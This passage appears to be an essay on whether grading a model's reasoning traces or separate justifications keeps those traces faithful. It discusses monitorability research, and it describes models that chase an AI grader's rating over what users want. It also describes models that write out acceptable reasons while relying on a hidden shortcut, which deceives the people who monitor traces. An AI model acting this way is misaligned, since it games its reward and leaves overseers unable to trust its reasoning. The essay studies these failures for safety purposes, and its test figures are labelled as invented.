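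In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi gives his impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even when this isn't what the user wanted. He doesn't measure this, and an impression can't show what in the model's training caused it.

Rewarding the grade can also make a trace less faithful, even if every argument in it is sound. A grader of justification would mark down the model that openly judged 91 by its last digit. Training could lead the model to look for factors and use them, which would be a real improvement. It could also lead the model to write out the factors while still relying on the last digit. The two traces would be identical and earn the same reward, so the grade would not favour actually using the factors.

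People who rely on traces to notice misconduct could lose that evidence just as the traces begin to look more trustworthy.

Researchers' views of process supervision have shifted. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues called it "inherently safer" than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that it might make traces less faithful to how models reach their decisions. Bowen Baker of OpenAI co-wrote both papers. The later paper still allows that process supervision could make models reason more safely, and says that developers might reasonably accept slightly less informative traces in return for dramatically better behaviour.

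The risk probably depends on the task. If a model can reach the answer only by working through the steps in its trace, it can't easily write a good argument while relying on something else. On a question it can answer immediately, a reward for good reasons may change only what it writes. Korbak and colleagues point out that even on hard problems, some of the reasoning that matters may not appear in the trace.

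### Grading a separate justification

One remedy is to have the model work on the problem in a trace that the grader never sees, then write a separate justification for the reader, which the grader marks. Mathematicians do much the same when they publish a proof and throw away their rough work. DeepSeekMath-V2 is close to this, since its reward depends on the written proof and self-assessment.

This arrangement lets the working trace contain false starts and half-formed ideas, which would lose marks in a finished argument but may help the model find the answer. The reader gets a shorter text, organised as an argument. A researcher can also compare the two texts and, if the justification relies on a reason that never came up in the working, ask why.

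But hiding the trace from the grader doesn't isolate it from the reward. Reinforcement learning makes whole attempts more or less likely, so traces that lead to highly graded justifications become more common even though nobody has graded the traces. The same network also usually writes both the trace and the justification, so according to Korbak and colleagues, training it to produce presentable output may change how it writes its trace. They don't know how strong these indirect effects are.

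A developer could measure these effects by training three copies of a model, rewarding one for answers alone, one for the grade of its trace and one for the grade of a separate justification. The developer would then run the hint test on each copy. Suppose the working traces acknowledge a hint that changed the answer 70% of the time in the first copy, 40% in the second and 65% in the third (these figures are invented). Grading a separate justification would then have avoided most of the drop. If the third figure were 45%, the separate justification would hardly be worth the extra text.

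Using a different model to write the justification would remove the effect of shared weights, as long as the grade was used to train only that model. The second model would then give reasons for an answer it didn't produce. Those reasons would be enough for a mathematician checking a proof, but not for the loan applicant refused because of her postcode, since a skilled writer could make an excellent case for refusing her based on her low income.

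A separate justification can therefore get full marks for its premises and support even if the answer doesn't depend on it. To test whether it does, a researcher still has to change the stated reason and see whether the answer changes, or compare the justification with the working trace. The comparison must not feed into training, because rewarding the model when the two texts agree would let the trace affect the reward directly, which the arrangement was meant to prevent. Even then, Korbak and colleagues warn that developers who repeatedly use what they read in traces to correct their training environments may gradually influence what later traces contain.
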